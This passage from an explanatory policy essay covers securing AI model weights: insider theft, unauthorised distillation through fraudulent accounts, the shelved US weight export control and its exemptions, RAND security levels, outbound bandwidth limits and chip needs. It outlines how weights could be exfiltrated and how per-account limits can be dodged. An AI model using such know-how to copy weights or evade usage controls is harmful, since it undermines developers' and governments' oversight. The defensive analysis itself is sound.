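In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential information about the company's AI chips and data centres. The case didn't involve a leading model's weights, but it shows that an employee with legitimate access can steal AI secrets. Google was much better placed than any border officer to notice what he was copying.

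Companies have reasons not to publicise thefts, and may not notice when someone copies a file. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that theft is rare.

### Learning from a model's answers

A company can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model, with its own weights, to produce similar answers. The teacher's weights never leave the data centre.

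Distillation is a standard and often lawful technique. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 training examples, most of them generated with R1, to improve several smaller open models. If each example were 20 kilobytes, the set would be 16 gigabytes, less than 2% of the size of a one-terabyte model.

The dispute is over companies that use a competitor's model in this way without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both companies are describing competitors, and outsiders can't easily check their claims.

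Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they don't show how much the three companies gained. A student model usually learns some of its teacher's abilities better than others, and its developer still needs a capable starting model and chips to train it. Distillation can reduce the cost of catching up, but it doesn't give the developer a copy of the teacher's weights.

It is also the hardest of these flows to stop on a network, because the service exists to send answers to customers. The company that runs the model can check who its customers are, limit their use and look for suspicious patterns. But if it closes one account, the user may open another, much as new sites replaced kino.to.

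### The US control that never took effect

In January 2025 the US government tried to control closed weights directly through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items and would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country.

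BIS said it focused on weights rather than the rest of the software because a model's basic design is often public, or competitors can work it out, whereas finding good weights takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. BIS also argued that storing a model anywhere outside the United States raises the risk of theft, even if a trusted company holds it in an allied country. It therefore wanted companies to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security.

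Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the control's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but collecting and preparing the data did not, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A developer that used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to fine-tune it would have crossed the threshold.

The control's exemptions left much of the flow of weights unrestricted. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the control did not cover open weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open one. Each release of a more powerful open model would therefore have exempted more closed models. Companies headquartered in the United States and some allied countries could also send controlled weights abroad without applying for a licence, except to countries under US arms embargoes.

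So 4E091 would mainly have governed where law-abiding companies stored their models. That could have reduced theft by keeping weights out of poorly protected data centres. But thieves would have ignored the licence requirement, and a model trained on a controlled model's answers could have stayed below the threshold.

Nobody can measure how well the control would have worked, because the government never enforced it. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration shelved the rule that month. The entry for weights was removed on November 19, 2026, along with a related provision for weights produced abroad, according to the National Law Review.

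The rule that replaced it limits remote access to chips but has no equivalent control on the weights trained on those chips, so Chinese companies can still bring home models they train lawfully abroad.

US officials have also tried to control weights through chip licences. Under the 2026 policy for licensed chip sales to China, an applicant whose customer plans to rent out computing power must give assurances that the customer won't pass weights that users train on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name unless BIS agrees, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS can punish a breach by refusing later licences, but it first has to discover the transfer, which creates no customs record.

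### Control at the source

If weights are hard to stop in transit, the best place to control them is where the developer stores them. Unlike a government along the route, the developer knows which machines hold the model and who can use them.

The research organisation RAND set out what this requires in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels describe the attackers that a developer should probably be able to stop:

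1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal groups and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations.
5. The highest-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations.

RAND recommends storing weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. Each additional storage site gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. If they have a 1% chance a year of succeeding at any one site, their chance of succeeding at one or more of 20 similar sites is about 18%. But limiting the number of sites can be difficult, as BIS acknowledged in 2025, because American companies may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

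Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 1 megabit a second, copying 1 terabyte takes 93 days, which gives security staff time to notice the transfer. Because a model's answers are far smaller than its weights, the limit hinders copying the weights far more than sending answers.

However, the limit can't be lower than the service's customers need. A site that sends out 1 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day at 4 bytes each needs an average of only 0.37 megabits a second. A site with 100 times the traffic needs 37 megabits a second, which is enough to send a terabyte in two and a half days, so its owner would have to check the content of outgoing data as well as the amount.

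Some companies have adopted these measures voluntarily. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited outgoing data and required a second person to approve access to the weights. It designed these controls mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, not the most capable governments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used RAND's levels as a guide and recommended stronger security for models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

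A company can revise its voluntary security commitments, and outsiders have few ways to check whether it keeps them. Strict security also slows researchers, who need frequent access to the models they are improving. Companies in a close race may therefore choose less protection than their government wants. A law requiring secure storage could address this at home, but it wouldn't apply to foreign developers or open models.

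The outgoing network link from where the weights are stored is, in a sense, a transit chokepoint, since every copy stolen over the network has to pass through it. It works as one only because it is right next to the source and its owner controls all of it. Once one copy gets past, it can travel by a practically unlimited number of routes.

### Weights still need chips

Chip controls can reduce the value of stolen weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 of them. In practice, a user would probably run it on two servers with eight chips each.

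A university or a military unit could obtain 16 chips, which is far fewer than the 29,000 in the earlier example of a large training run. Serving the public takes many more. Suppose 100 million people each receive 2,000 tokens a day, and 16 chips can produce 5,000 tokens a second. The service would need about 7,400 chips even if demand were steady, and more to handle busy hours.

A shortage of chips would therefore limit a company that wanted to offer a stolen model to millions of customers, or run thousands of copies to speed up its own research. It would do much less to stop a small group from using one copy to plan a cyberattack. The value of chip controls to a government depends on which of these uses worries it more.

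### The value of delay

A delay can also be worthwhile because models age quickly. Suppose a closed model is six months ahead of the best open one. Thieves who get its weights immediately gain a six-month advantage, but if good security delays them by five months, that advantage shrinks to one month. By then the developer may have a better model, which the thieves would have to steal all over again.

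This argument is strongest for commercial and military competition, where having a better model than a rival matters most. It is weaker for dangerous knowledge, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model appears. Delay still gives governments time to prepare, for instance by improving vaccines or repairing vulnerable software, but it reduces the danger only if they use that time.
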